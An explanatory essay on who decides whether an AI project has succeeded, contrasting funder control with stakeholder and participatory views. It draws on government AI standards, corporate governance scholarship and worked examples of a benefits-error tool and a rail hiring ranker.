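# Who decides whether an AI project has succeeded: funders and affected publics

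## What a success criterion is and who can set it

A success criterion is a statement of what a project must achieve, and how well, to count as having worked. Every project that builds or adopts artificial intelligence has one, written or unwritten. The funder, which is the company, investor, foundation or public body that pays for the project, usually chooses it. Other people may judge the result differently. A bank may count a credit-scoring model as a success because fewer loans go bad, even though the model also rejects applicants who would have repaid. Those applicants are part of the affected public, which is everyone whose life or work a project changes, whether or not they use or fund it.

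Opinions on who should choose the success criterion fall roughly into four groups. Some people would leave the choice to the funders. Others want managers to weigh the interests of every stakeholder, meaning anyone who can affect an organisation's work or is affected by it. A third group goes further and would give affected people a share in the decision itself. A fourth cares less about who decides than about whether the decision rests on good reasons and is reviewed by independent judges. All four have to deal with the fact that judging whether a project worked involves several choices.

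### From purpose to decision

Someone states a purpose, such as paying benefits correctly. Someone turns it into a criterion, for example that a new tool should pick out faulty claims better than staff do. Someone then chooses a metric, the quantity to measure (say, the share of flagged claims that are faulty), and a threshold, the level the metric must reach. Finally, someone looks at the result and decides whether to deploy the system, repair it or drop it.

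No step follows automatically from the one before. "Paying benefits correctly" means avoiding underpayment as well as overpayment, so a team that measures only overpayment has made a choice, even if nobody on the team noticed. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019), which draws on six months of fieldwork with a company's data science team, suggests that such choices often go unexamined. It found that turning a broad goal into something a model can predict was "always negotiated and elastic", and that moral considerations rarely came up explicitly. The study covers one team at one company, so it shows how the process can go but is weak evidence of how often it goes that way.

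The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) applies to government agencies that build, buy or use AI. An agency must first define the problem, identify the people it affects and compare AI with non-AI alternatives, so it can still decide to build nothing. It then selects metrics. Later, when it trains or adapts a model, it must set assessment criteria, and the notes to that requirement mention quality thresholds, tolerance for error and the error rates of humans doing similar work. If the model still falls short after repeated refinement, the agency can create a new model, retire the old one or update the business requirements. Because the requirements can be updated, a project that misses its target can still become a success if someone with authority changes the target.

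The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 12*, "Define success criteria", requires agencies to "identify, assess, and select metrics appropriate to the AI system". The notes suggest eleven types of metric, ranging from financial returns and social outcomes to accuracy, bias, reliability and how often staff use the system. The Digital Transformation Agency warns that a single metric can create false confidence. It also tells officials to consider which errors do more harm, for example missing a cyberattack (a false negative) or treating a legitimate user as a threat (a false positive).

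This is sensible advice, but Statement 12 does not specify who selects the metrics. The most relevant line is about documenting the trade-offs and making sure that stakeholders understand them. That line is in the explanatory notes, which are guidance unless the text specifies otherwise, according to the introduction to the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI technical standard*. The same introduction makes business leadership teams accountable for deployment and has technical leads translate the standard into system requirements, so these two groups most likely choose the metrics. Members of the public, researchers and advocacy groups appear as "civil society", which can investigate government AI, publish findings and help to shape policy in general, but this does not give them a role in writing the criteria for a particular system.

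Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, find the same pattern across machine learning, where a small number of decision-makers typically makes the consequential choices. They treat authorising the use, choosing objectives and metrics, and deciding on deployment as separate decisions, and outsiders could share in each. They also note that agreeing a threshold in advance may not settle the matter, because people can disagree about whether the system has met it. An example in the Australian standard illustrates this: a cancer detector that is 90 per cent accurate overall could still perform badly on a minority population. If the threshold was 90 per cent, the detector meets it on average, but patients from that minority would have good reason to dispute the result.

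### One set of figures, two verdicts

An invented example shows how much can depend on the threshold alone. A benefits department receives 10,000 applications, of which 300 contain serious errors. Caseworkers flag 1,200 applications as suspect and find 200 of the errors. The department then tries an AI tool on the same applications (Amsterdam and other cities have tried similar tools). The tool flags 1,000 and also finds 200 errors. A flag is wrongful if nothing is wrong with the application.

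| | Caseworkers | AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Applications flagged | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| Errors found | 200 | 200 |
| Errors missed | 100 | 100 |
| Wrongful flags | 1,000 | 800 |
| Hit rate (errors found ÷ applications flagged) | 16.7% | 20% |
| Wrongful flags per error found | 5 | 4 |

The department's test requires the tool to have a higher hit rate than the caseworkers. The tool's rate is 20% and theirs is 16.7%, so the project has succeeded by that test. The applicants' test allows at most one wrongful flag for each error found. The tool produces four, so the project fails it.

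The department and the applicants both read the data correctly, and their metrics are equivalent. If the hit rate is *p*, there are (1 − *p*)/*p* wrongful flags for each error found, so a hit rate of 20% means four wrongful flags per error. The applicants' limit of one wrongful flag per error therefore requires a hit rate of at least 50%, and a tool that finds 200 errors could flag at most 400 applications. The two sides disagree about the threshold because the department compares the tool with the process it would replace, while the applicants hold it to a fixed standard of decent treatment.

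The caseworkers also fail the applicants' test, at five to one. If the department scraps the tool and returns to manual checks, 200 more people face a wrongful flag and the department catches no additional errors. Some applicants might therefore accept the tool as the less harmful option. Others might reject both and ask for fewer checks, even if more errors were missed. A taxpayer who cares only about missed errors would see 100 in both columns and question whether the tool was worth the money. The table also doesn't show who the 800 are. If most of them came from one neighbourhood or spoke one language, applicants might reasonably prefer the caseworkers' 1,000 wrongful flags if those were spread more evenly.

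### Where the numbers come from

Someone also had to define "serious error", a phrase the table uses without defining. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts a framework from the social sciences that divides measurement into four levels. The background concept is the loose cluster of meanings people attach to a word. The systematised concept is one explicit definition drawn from that cluster, including what an observer would look for. The measurement instrument is whatever produces the numbers, such as a classifier, a scoring rule or a set of instructions for human raters. The measurement is the resulting number.

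In the invented benefits case, the background concept of error includes fraud, honest slips on a long form and the department's own mistakes. A systematised concept might be "an overpayment of more than 500 euros resulting from false information in the application". The instrument could be a senior caseworker with a checklist, and the measurement is 300. If the definition also included underpayments and the department's mistakes, the measurement would change, and the hit rates probably would too.

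Wallach and colleagues work through a harder case, measuring how much text demeaning to social groups a language model produces. They first choose which groups to cover, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They then pick observable signs, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease, and define the total as the number of times these signs occur. Last, they turn to the instrument and must decide who will read the model's outputs and count the signs. The readers could be sociolinguists, who know the patterns of demeaning language; members of the groups, who know it from experience; or crowdworkers, who cost less.

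The reason for keeping the levels apart is partly political, because people who could never debug a classifier can still dispute the definition (are these the right signs?). In an example from the paper, a disabled person might object that the list of signs leaves out the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational". According to Wallach and colleagues, machine-learning researchers often go straight from the loose idea to the instrument. The choice of meaning is then hidden in annotation guidelines and scoring rules, where outsiders struggle to find it. Writing the definition down makes participation possible but doesn't ensure it, and Wallach and colleagues concede that a team can use their framework without talking to anybody.

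Even experts can want to know different things about a model's "mathematical ability", the example Branford and Kraft (2026) use in *The Benchmark Trap*. A software engineer may want to know how accurate the model is in one application, while a cognitive scientist may want to know how its abilities compare with human ones. A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, could serve the engineer well but mislead the scientist. Branford and Kraft argue that many AI benchmarks lack construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure.

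### Four roles

So far we have discussed only a department and its applicants, but most AI projects also have a developer, who builds the system, and users, who operate it. Users and affected people are easy to confuse because, with consumer software, they are often the same people. NIST's *Appendix A*, part of an AI risk framework from the US standards agency, distinguishes end users, who interact with the system for some purpose, from affected individuals and communities, who "do not necessarily interact with the deployed system".

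*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) gives an illustrative case in which a different party fills each of the four roles. The funder is a publicly owned rail operator with 1,000 employees that wants to quickly fill many safety-critical controller posts across 20 regions. The developer is an outside vendor, which supplies a tool that ranks applicants and predicts their success in the job. The users are human resources staff, who query the tool through a chatbot. The job applicants are the affected public, and they may never see the software that ranks them. Passengers arguably belong to the affected public too, since their safety depends on who gets the job.

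Each party could call the tool a success on different grounds. The vendor markets it as faster and more consistent. Staff might ask whether it saves time or creates rework, and an applicant might ask whether qualified people are considered fairly. Holmes and colleagues propose a procedure for making such concerns measurable, and they recommend drawing on those who stand to gain or lose from how the criteria are set. But the people closest to an evaluation tend to choose its questions, and the paper's own table follows this pattern. Three of its four priorities (productivity, over-reliance on the tool, and liability shifting to frontline workers) concern the operator's workforce. Only the fourth, about who benefits and who absorbs new risks, clearly covers applicants.

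### Being counted and having a say

A funder can take applicants' interests seriously without giving applicants any part in the decision. *Evaluating and prioritising artificial intelligence projects* (Hajkowicz, 2025), a guide from Australia's national science agency, describes several ways to count a project's effects. A financial appraisal measures what the investing organisation gets back. A benefit-cost analysis adds up gains and losses across society, so it counts a worker's loss of a job to the system as a cost, even if the worker doesn't know the analysis exists.

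The guide also recommends a weighted scorecard for projects with mixed aims. The organisation lists its criteria, gives each a weight, scores every project against them and adds up the weighted scores. Hajkowicz calls consultation with affected communities vital for public projects, but the weights come from discussion among "decision-makers and key stakeholders", who may or may not include those communities. Whoever sets the weights decides how much ethical risk a good financial return can offset, and being consulted does not by itself give a community a say in that decision.

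The Australian standard makes a similar distinction. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 10* requires agencies to identify the human values at stake ("must"), and its notes suggest surveys, interviews and workshops for this. It only recommends that agencies involve users in the design ("should"), and users are not always the people affected. The ACLU, the American civil-liberties organisation, objected to this sort of arrangement in its comments on a draft of the NIST framework. It argued that affected communities should be "key decision-makers" in the life of an AI system, with more than a "consultative" role. That comes close to giving them standing, meaning a recognised right to take part in setting the criteria or to challenge them.

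Between a survey and full control there is a good deal of room, which Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, divide into four modes of participation. The benefits department can serve to illustrate each:

- Consult: the department asks applicants how they would rank several possible thresholds, then sets one itself.
- Include: applicants discuss the options at length, though the department has drawn up the list.
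- Collaborate: applicants help to write the candidate tests from which the department selects.
- Own: applicants shape the procedure as well as the outcome, and can conclude that the department should not use a tool at all.

Delgado and colleagues examined 80 research papers on AI projects that used participatory methods. All 80 projects let stakeholders influence the user interface. Eight involved them in shaping the system's scope and purpose, and eight took their input on the model, its objective or its decision thresholds. None let them rule out AI, since each began as an AI project. In 74 of the 80, the project leads picked the participants. These projects set out to involve stakeholders, so typical AI projects probably give them less influence.

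The researchers also interviewed 12 of the papers' authors, many of whom wanted to take participation further than time, money and management allowed. One described performance targets that "come from the top of the organization, and then trickle down". Another defended two hours of participation as better than none. Delgado and colleagues use their scale to describe how much power people have, and do not claim that every project should aim for ownership.

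## The view that those who pay should decide

Many people think that whoever pays for a project should decide whether it has succeeded, though their reasons vary with the kind of funder. For companies, they argue that the owners bear the losses, that a manager with one aim is easier to hold to account than a manager with several, and that people who dislike a product can refuse it. When a government pays, they argue that voters have already had their say, and when a donor pays, that the money is the donor's own.

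### Whose money is at stake

The economist Milton Friedman (1970) argues in *A Friedman doctrine* that because a company executive is employed by the owners, the executive should run the business as they wish. He expects most owners to want to make as much money as possible while obeying the law and "ethical custom", but his principle also covers owners with other aims, such as people who set up a corporation to run a hospital or a school.

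Suppose a bank executive loosens a credit-scoring model so that more poor applicants get loans, and this lowers the bank's earnings. In Friedman's view, the executive is spending the shareholders' money if returns fall, the customers' if prices rise, and the employees' if wages drop. Friedman considers this a tax, and nobody elected the executive to impose it or decide how to spend it. He also doubts that executives would spend the money well, since skill at running a company doesn't make anyone an expert on inflation or poverty.

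The legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued in a 1991 book that shareholders have the right incentives to decide, because they receive most of the gain from a good decision and most of the loss from a bad one. Lenders have fixed claims on a company and employees generally negotiate their pay in advance, so shareholders get whatever is left. Kovvali and Strine (2022) quote this argument in *The Win-Win That Wasn’t* in order to attack it. If a warehouse company spends 50 million on routing software that never works, the staff still get their wages and the bank still gets its interest, at least while the company survives.

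Kovvali and Strine reply that shareholders often collect returns for years and leave the loss to other people, such as customers injured by a product or workers whose pension plan failed. They cite an estimate that economic growth accounted for all of the rise in the value of American shares between 1952 and 1988, but only 25 per cent of the rise between 1989 and 2017. The estimate attributes another 44 per cent of the later rise to a shift of rewards to shareholders, mainly at the expense of labour. These figures cover a whole economy and can't show that shareholder control caused the shift, but they count against Easterbrook and Fischel's further claim that maximising profits for shareholders helps everyone else "automatically".

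This objection is weaker against Friedman's own claim, because an owner who bears only part of the loss could still have the right to direct an employee. That right is harder to defend when the rest of the loss falls on people who never agreed to bear it.

### When outsiders carry the cost

A project might cost its funder 6 and bring the funder 10, while people outside it lose 7. The funder would record a gain of 4 and call the project a success, even though the funder and those people together would be worse off by 3.

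Friedman's allies answer that the funder should be made to pay for the harm, which doesn't require asking the outsiders anything. Easterbrook and Fischel thought that society could change either the prices a company faces or how the company is run, and that the second would produce less wealth and less social benefit. The table shows what happens to the project under different rules, assuming any payment for the harm goes to the people who suffered it.

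| | Funder | Outsiders | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder pays nothing for the harm | +4 | −7 | −3 |
| Outsiders recover half their loss in court | +0.5 | −3.5 | −3 |
| Funder must pay for all the harm and drops the project | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Funder must pay for all the harm and spends 2 to cut it from 7 to 1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |

A charge equal to the harm would turn the funder's gain of 4 into a loss of 3, so the funder would drop the project or redesign it. The redesign in the last row costs 2 and would save the funder 6 under the charge, but it saves the funder nothing if there is no charge. The charge also wouldn't stop a project whose gain exceeds its harm. If the outsiders lost only 3, the funder could pay them in full and still come out 1 ahead.

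Liability works in a similar way after the event, but only if the outsiders can find out what harmed them and prove it. In the second row they recover half their loss, and the funder still makes 0.5 and goes ahead. Damages transfer money without undoing the harm, so the total stays at −3. The project becomes unprofitable only if the funder expects to pay more than 4/7 of the harm, or about 57 per cent. That share is hard to reach for automated decisions, because a job applicant whom a ranking tool wrongly puts in 400th place, for example, may never learn that the tool exists.

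Regulators can ban the project or order the redesign without any lawsuits, but they need to know that the redesign is possible and roughly what it costs. Every one of these rules also requires someone to estimate the loss, given here as 7. The cost of a burst pipe is fairly easy to estimate, but the cost of a wrongful flag is much harder because it may include weeks without income and the strain of being under suspicion. If the funder supplies the estimate, it will probably be low.

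The rules also have to exist. Kovvali and Strine's main complaint is that Easterbrook and Fischel assumed outside institutions would protect everyone else, while companies were using shareholders' capital to weaken those institutions. In the example, if no redesign is available, the funder would gain by spending up to 4 on lobbying against the charge. A defender of funder control can say that this calls for limits on lobbying and does not entitle outsiders to a seat in the company. That seems right, but until such limits work, a profit of 4 is poor evidence that the project did any good.

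### One aim or several

The philosopher R. Edward Freeman popularized the view that managers should instead look after everyone the company affects. In *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2001), the economist Michael Jensen objects that managers with several aims and no way to weigh them against each other can't be held accountable, since almost any decision will serve one of the aims. Jensen proposes "enlightened value maximization", in which managers pay attention to employees, customers and neighbours, but choose whatever most increases the firm's long-run value when those groups' interests conflict.

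The problem also arises outside companies. Suppose the benefits department's tool has two settings. The loose one finds 200 errors and wrongly flags 800 people, as in the earlier example, while the strict one finds 150 errors and wrongly flags 250 people. A manager told to "catch errors and treat people fairly" could pick either setting and claim success.

Suppose the department gives each setting one point for every error found and subtracts *w* points for every wrongful flag. The loose setting scores 200 − 800*w* and the strict one 150 − 250*w*, so they tie when *w* is 1/11. If *w* is 1/20, the loose setting scores higher, 160 to 137.5. If *w* is 1/5, the strict setting scores higher, 100 to 40. Once someone has fixed *w*, the manager has a single number to maximise and can't excuse poor results on one aim by pointing to the other.

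A weighted sum is therefore a single aim, even if it includes the interests of people who pay nothing. Jensen's argument is a sound objection to a list of aims without weights. It doesn't establish who should set the weights, and neither does the Australian scorecard guide.

Someone on Jensen's side could reply that prices already provide the weights in a company's market value, whereas people will lobby over *w* and try to change it once the results are in. This is a fair point about companies. But a benefits department has no market value to maximise, and it can't avoid choosing a weight. If it picks the loose setting, it has implicitly decided that *w* is below 1/11.

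### What the owners want

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) agree with Friedman that a company should serve its shareholders, but they don't think shareholders care only about money. People pay extra for fair-trade coffee and electric cars. Someone who would spend $100 to prevent $120 worth of pollution would presumably want a company they own to do the same.

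Friedman's followers would say a company should make money and leave its owners to do good with it. Hart and Zingales accept this for charity, because a shareholder can donate a dividend as easily as the company can donate its profits. As a counterexample, they cite Walmart's sale of high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass killings. Shareholders who worry about shootings could spend their dividends on gun control, but it might be more effective for Walmart to stop selling the magazines. Hart and Zingales conclude that Friedman is right only if companies can separate profit from harm, or if the government makes them bear the full cost of the harm.

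Otherwise they recommend letting shareholders vote on the broad outlines of policy. In their model each shareholder gives the harm to others a weight λ between 0 (no concern) and 1 (full concern), and votes for the cleaner option if

profit if clean > profit if dirty − λ × harm.

In the case above, dropping the project yields 0, and going ahead yields 4 but causes a harm of 7. A shareholder votes to drop it if 0 > 4 − 7λ, that is, if λ > 4/7. The threshold is the same as in the liability case because the project stops once the funder counts more than four-sevenths of the harm, whether because of legal liability or the owners' conscience.

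A λ of 4/7 requires shareholders to care a great deal about others. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) finds, more hopefully, that a vote produces the best outcome for society as long as most shareholders care even slightly about others. The two papers differ over how responsible a small shareholder feels. Someone who owns a millionth of the company loses 0.000004 if it drops the project, while society gains 3. In the later paper, the shareholder weighs the full 3, so a λ of 0.01 is ample. In the earlier one, the shareholder feels responsible for only a millionth of the harm, so the size of the holding cancels out and λ must again reach 4/7.

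Theory can't establish which of these describes real shareholders. Broccardo and colleagues report that 20 per cent of environmental and social proposals won a majority of shareholder votes in 2021, up from 3 per cent in 2016. So majorities of this kind can form, but most such proposals still fail.

Takeovers can also undo what the owners want. Suppose a clean company is worth $100 and would be worth $150 if it polluted. A buyer who cares only about money can offer $120, start polluting and gain $30. A buyer who pays $150 for the dirty company and cleans it up loses $50. Hart and Zingales call the result "amoral drift", though they think changes in American takeover law have made it less serious. They doubt that founders can prevent it by writing a social mission into the charter, as benefit corporations do. They also concede that if shareholders' social views differ enough, maximizing market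 value might be the best workable compromise.

None of this gives outsiders a vote. Their loss of 7 counts only as far as the median shareholder cares about it.

### Who can refuse

Friedman argues that in an ideal free market all cooperation is voluntary, so people either benefit from a deal or stay out of it. This gives funders a reason to choose sensible criteria. If a company judges its chatbot by hours of use and customers find it tiresome, they will leave, and the company will have to reconsider its criterion. Leaving takes little effort, so even people who would never attend a public meeting can express their preferences this way. This is probably the best argument for letting those who fund consumer products decide whether they have succeeded.

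Letting those who pay decide does less for people who were never customers. Others can act on their behalf by boycotting a company's products or selling its shares, but Broccardo and colleagues show why this often fails. When conscientious investors sell their shares, the price falls and less scrupulous investors buy them, as hedge funds have done with oil companies. In their model, unless the most socially responsible people are willing to bear most of the clean-up cost, the only stable outcome is that nobody boycotts or divests. Boycotts and divestment can even do harm by pushing companies into a clean-up that costs more than the damage it prevents. Unlike voting, though, they can still achieve something when most investors are purely selfish.

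A welfare applicant is in a worse position than the customer or the investor, because there is no rival benefits department and anyone who refuses to be checked gives up the benefits. The job applicant at the rail operator is somewhere in between, able to apply elsewhere, though this helps much less if other employers buy the same ranking tool. Friedman accepts that unanimous agreement is sometimes impossible and that politics must then decide, so on his principles the welfare applicant has to rely on elections for protection.

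### When voters are the funder

Friedman's complaint about executives who "tax" shareholders can also support letting public funders decide. Governments have constitutions, parliaments and courts so that taxes and spending follow the public's wishes as far as possible. An elected government that pays for a benefits tool has a mandate that no executive has. If a panel of applicants could set the tool's threshold, a small group would be directing everyone's money. Friedman objects to activists who press companies to do what they couldn't persuade a majority of citizens to support, and a taxpayer might make the same objection to the panel.

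The weakness of this argument is that elections decide very little about any particular project. Voters choose between parties on dozens of issues, but not on the acceptable number of wrongful flags. In practice officials set that number, and the Australian standard seems to be written on that assumption. Benefit applicants are also a minority, and some of them may be foreign residents without a vote. Hart and Zingales doubt the political process too, and point out that some aims, such as treating workers with dignity, are hard to write into a regulation. Supporters of the all-affected principle, under which everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, would include people in other countries whom a project harms.

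Defenders of elected government can answer that voters hold ministers responsible for what officials do, and that a legislature can tighten the rules when officials get it wrong. The legislature can also give applicants a say in setting the threshold. Because that say would come from the voters' representatives, it wouldn't compete with their authority.

### When the money is a gift

Friedman did not object to a sole proprietor giving up profit for a social cause, because the money is the proprietor's own. The same reasoning applies to donors. It matters for AI because some useful projects will never attract an investor. If a flood-warning model costs 6, earns nothing and saves poor farmers 9, someone has to donate the 6, and that donor may expect to choose the goal.

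The political theorist Rob Reich, writing in Boston Review, notes that a foundation escapes both checks discussed so far, since nobody can vote it out and it has no customers to lose. He also questions whether the money is entirely the donor's own. In a story he retells, the financier George Soros ended an argument at his foundation by saying that the money was his. A junior employee replied that about half of it would otherwise be in the Treasury. Reich puts the cost of American tax relief for charitable giving at $53.7 billion in 2011.

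Brody and Tyler (2012), in *How Public Is Private Philanthropy?*, reject the idea that tax relief gives the public control over philanthropy. The Philanthropy Roundtable, a donors' association, paid for their work but says it placed no restrictions on the content. In their account, donors and charities get tax relief in return for pursuing public purposes instead of private gain, and the government gains no further right to direct them. Businesses and homeowners also get tax breaks without their assets becoming public property. This looks like a strong reading of American law, but Brody and Tyler acknowledge that critics may have other grounds for control. Reich offers one in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, arguing that large-scale giving is an exercise of power with or without a tax break.

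Donors don't always keep the power to decide after they have paid. Elon Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million when it was a non-profit and later sued, claiming that its executives had enriched themselves by straying from the original mission (Legum, 2026, *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*). A jury rejected the lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict left Musk without the control he sought over OpenAI's aims, though it doesn't settle what donors in general can demand.

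Despite his criticisms, Reich defends foundations because they can pay for things that a majority wouldn't support and back risky experiments for longer than a company with quarterly results or a politician facing re-election. He admits that the variety they produce reflects the tastes of the rich. A response to his essay, Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery*, argues that the government could encourage variety and experiment without giving the wealthy more power.

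Reich's point about experiments is a good reason to let donors choose which problems to work on, but a much weaker reason to let them alone judge the results. Society learns from a failed experiment only if somebody reports the failure, and Reich notes that American foundations don't have to evaluate their grants and can keep the findings of any evaluation to themselves.

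## The view that decision-makers should weigh every stakeholder's interests

Many people who think a company owes something to outsiders still want its managers to make the decisions. They ask managers to weigh the interests of everyone a project affects, including people who paid nothing towards it. *Strategic Management* (Freeman, 1984) gave this view its best-known form and introduced the broad definition of a stakeholder as anyone who can affect an organisation or is affected by it. Its list includes owners, employees, customers, suppliers, governments, environmentalists, consumer advocates and the media. Freeman notes that government agencies have stakeholders too, so the idea also covers the benefits department.

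Freeman wrote for executives, and his argument is mostly practical. Consumer campaigns, new regulations and investigative reporters kept upsetting companies' plans, and managers tended to respond by playing what he calls "Blame the Stakeholder". He advises them to work out a strategy for each group and consider how each major issue affects several groups at once, but he doesn't expect them to meet every demand.

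This practical case is weaker for stakeholders who have little power over the firm. Freeman calls stakeholders legitimate only "in the very weak sense" that they are worth a manager's time because they can affect the firm's plans. That gives a bank good reason to listen to a consumer group with lawyers, but little reason to listen to an applicant whom its credit model wrongly rejected and who will leave without complaining. Freeman's definition covers both people who can affect the firm and people affected by it, and this applicant belongs only to the second group.

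### Does it happen, does it pay, is it owed?

In 1995 the business ethicists Thomas Donaldson and Lee Preston pointed out that writers on stakeholders were conflating several claims. TheorizeIt's *Stakeholder theory*, an online reference page, summarises their distinctions. The descriptive claim is that firms do attend to their stakeholders. The instrumental claim is that doing so helps firms reach conventional goals such as profit. The normative claim is that firms owe this attention to stakeholders, whose interests have value in themselves. Donaldson and Preston considered the normative claim the foundation of the theory.

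The instrumental and normative claims can support opposite decisions. Suppose the rail operator discovers that its ranking tool unfairly marks down applicants with foreign qualifications. Fixing the tool would cost 1 million, and a scandal would cost 5 million, so the fix pays for itself only if the chance of a scandal is above 20 per cent. If applicants never learn that software ranked them, the chance might be 2 per cent, and on instrumental grounds the operator should leave the tool alone. On normative grounds it should still fix the tool, because the applicants are treated just as unfairly whether or not they know about it.

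Jensen, who wanted managers to maximise long-run value, accepted the instrumental claim. Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020), in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, argue that it is equivalent to putting shareholders first. They reply that studies linking employee satisfaction to higher shareholder returns show only that some generous policies are profitable. A company that already pays enough to attract and keep good staff could still raise wages by cutting its dividend, which would help the staff and cost the shareholders. So the stakeholder view adds something new about who should define success only if it requires managers to do things for stakeholders that aren't profitable.

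### Whom managers are likely to heed

The management scholars Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood proposed in 1997 that managers' attention to a group depends on its power, its legitimacy and the urgency of its claim. A group has power if it can impose its will on the firm, for example by withholding money, labour or permission. It has legitimacy if people generally accept its claim as proper. Its claim is urgent if it is important and can't wait. The more of these attributes managers see in a group, the more attention they should give it, and a group with all three comes first.

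Here is one plausible way to apply this to the rail operator's ranking tool.

| Group | Power | Legitimacy | Urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government, as owner of the operator | High, through the budget | Yes | High while posts are empty |
| Recruitment staff | Some, since they can work around the tool | Yes | High only if the tool disrupts their work |
| Passengers | Little, unless a safety regulator acts for them | Yes | Low until there is an accident |
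| Wrongly rejected applicants | None | Yes | High, since the post will soon be filled |

Mitchell, Agle and Wood call groups like the rejected applicants "dependent" stakeholders, because they need someone with power to press their claim, such as a union, a newspaper, a court or a sympathetic manager. Legal rights to complain can give these groups some of the power they lack, if people know they have those rights.

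Screening by AI could make this dependence worse. In the model, only what managers perceive counts. An applicant who breaks down at a benefits office at least shows a caseworker that there is a problem, but a project team looking at a hit rate of 20 per cent doesn't see that distress. The 800 people the department's tool wrongly flags might have some power if they acted together, but they have no easy way to find one another.

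The model only predicts whom managers will heed and doesn't cover whom they should heed. If the prediction is right, managers are unlikely to look after the weak unless they are made to.

### What companies did after a public promise

The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, provided an unusually good test of this view in August 2019, when its members declared "a fundamental commitment to all of our stakeholders". The initial 181 signatories included the heads of Apple, Amazon and Walmart, and newspapers treated the statement as a historic break with putting shareholders first.

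Bebchuk and Tallarita doubted that the signatories planned to change anything. They reasoned that a board normally approves any major change of direction, so they contacted 173 of the companies to ask who had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 that gave a clear answer, 47 said the chief executive had approved it and the board had not. Most companies didn't reply, but it's hard to see why those that didn't would have been more likely to consult their boards.

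Joshua Bolten, the Roundtable's president, answered that most of the chief executives believed they were already running their companies this way, so they didn't need board approval. The Society for Corporate Governance, which represents corporate secretaries and other governance staff, replied similarly. Bebchuk and Tallarita take both replies as a concession, since a promise to carry on as before gives stakeholders nothing new. Bolten could still be right that the companies already treated stakeholders well, since a survey about board approval doesn't measure that.

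The companies' own rules count against Bolten, however. Bebchuk and Tallarita examined 20 companies whose chief executives sat on the Roundtable's board. Ten had amended their governance guidelines since the statement, but nine of those did not change their description of the company's purpose. The tenth, S&P Global, added that considering other stakeholders advances shareholders' interests, which repeats the instrumental claim. Directors' pay also counts against Bolten. Almost all of the large companies in the S&P 500 gave directors substantial amounts of stock, which made up more than half of their pay, and the usual arrangements did not reward them for how employees or neighbours fared.

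*Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2022), a follow-up study, covered 128 public companies over two years. Shareholders submitted more than 40 proposals about putting the statement into practice, and none of the companies accepted that it required any changes. All of them continued to align directors' pay with shareholder value, without using stakeholder metrics. The boards' formal measures of success stayed much the same, despite what the executives had promised.

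Lipton and Savitt (2021) responded in *More Myths from Lucian Bebchuk* that the researchers should have looked at what companies did, not at their documents. They argue that the existing rules already let directors consider stakeholders, so the documents didn't need to change. Their examples include JPMorgan Chase committing billions to minority communities and Nike designing a low-carbon shoe. Both are corporate lawyers, and Martin Lipton has long promoted stakeholder governance.

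They are right that governance guidelines don't reliably show how a company treats a warehouse worker. But their examples don't show that any company put stakeholders ahead of profit, since a company may also profit from selling a low-carbon shoe. A better test, which neither side offers, would compare how workers and customers fared before and after 2019 at companies that signed and at similar companies that didn't.

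There is some evidence about how corporate leaders behave, though it comes from the same critics. Several American states have "constituency statutes", which let directors consider groups other than shareholders. Bebchuk and Tallarita report that corporate leaders didn't use this freedom to protect stakeholders. In related work with Kobi Kastiel, they found no difference between leaders who were allowed to consider stakeholders and leaders who were required to. This evidence is harder for Lipton and Savitt to dismiss because it concerns what leaders did when they were allowed to help stakeholders.

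### Who does the weighing?

Even a well-meaning manager would have to decide whose interests count. Bebchuk and Tallarita ask whether a company that moves a factory should consider the people who will get jobs at the new site as well as those who lose them at the old one, and whether it matters if the new site is abroad. The same problem arises every time an operator runs a ranking tool, because each applicant who moves up the list pushes somebody else down. The operator also has to decide whether a small benefit to many passengers outweighs a serious loss to a few applicants.

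Colin Mayer, a supporter of stakeholder governance, replies that leaders often face hard choices without clear answers, and that this is no reason to reject the view. That seems fair, and Bebchuk and Tallarita say they don't reject it on that ground. They argue that everything then depends on the leaders' discretion, so their incentives matter a great deal.

Mayer and Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, would require leaders to balance stakeholders' interests instead of merely permitting it. They expect such a duty to change what executives consider normal, even if courts rarely enforce it. Bebchuk and Tallarita doubt this, because executives' pay would still discourage such balancing and outsiders could hardly tell whether leaders had done it in good faith. Courts could examine each decision on its merits, but judges would then do much of the weighing, which few supporters of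 the stakeholder view want.

### A duty that few people can enforce

Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, already imposes roughly this duty on companies that opt into it. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a public benefit corporation is a for-profit company that names at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation, the document that establishes it. Section 365(a) requires the directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of "those materially affected by the corporation's conduct", and the named benefit.

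Someone wrongly rejected by an AI tool might well count as materially affected by the company that made it, but under section 365(b), directors owe such people no duty on account of that interest. The section also makes the duty to balance easy to satisfy. A decision passes if the directors are informed, have no conflict of interest, and haven't chosen something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

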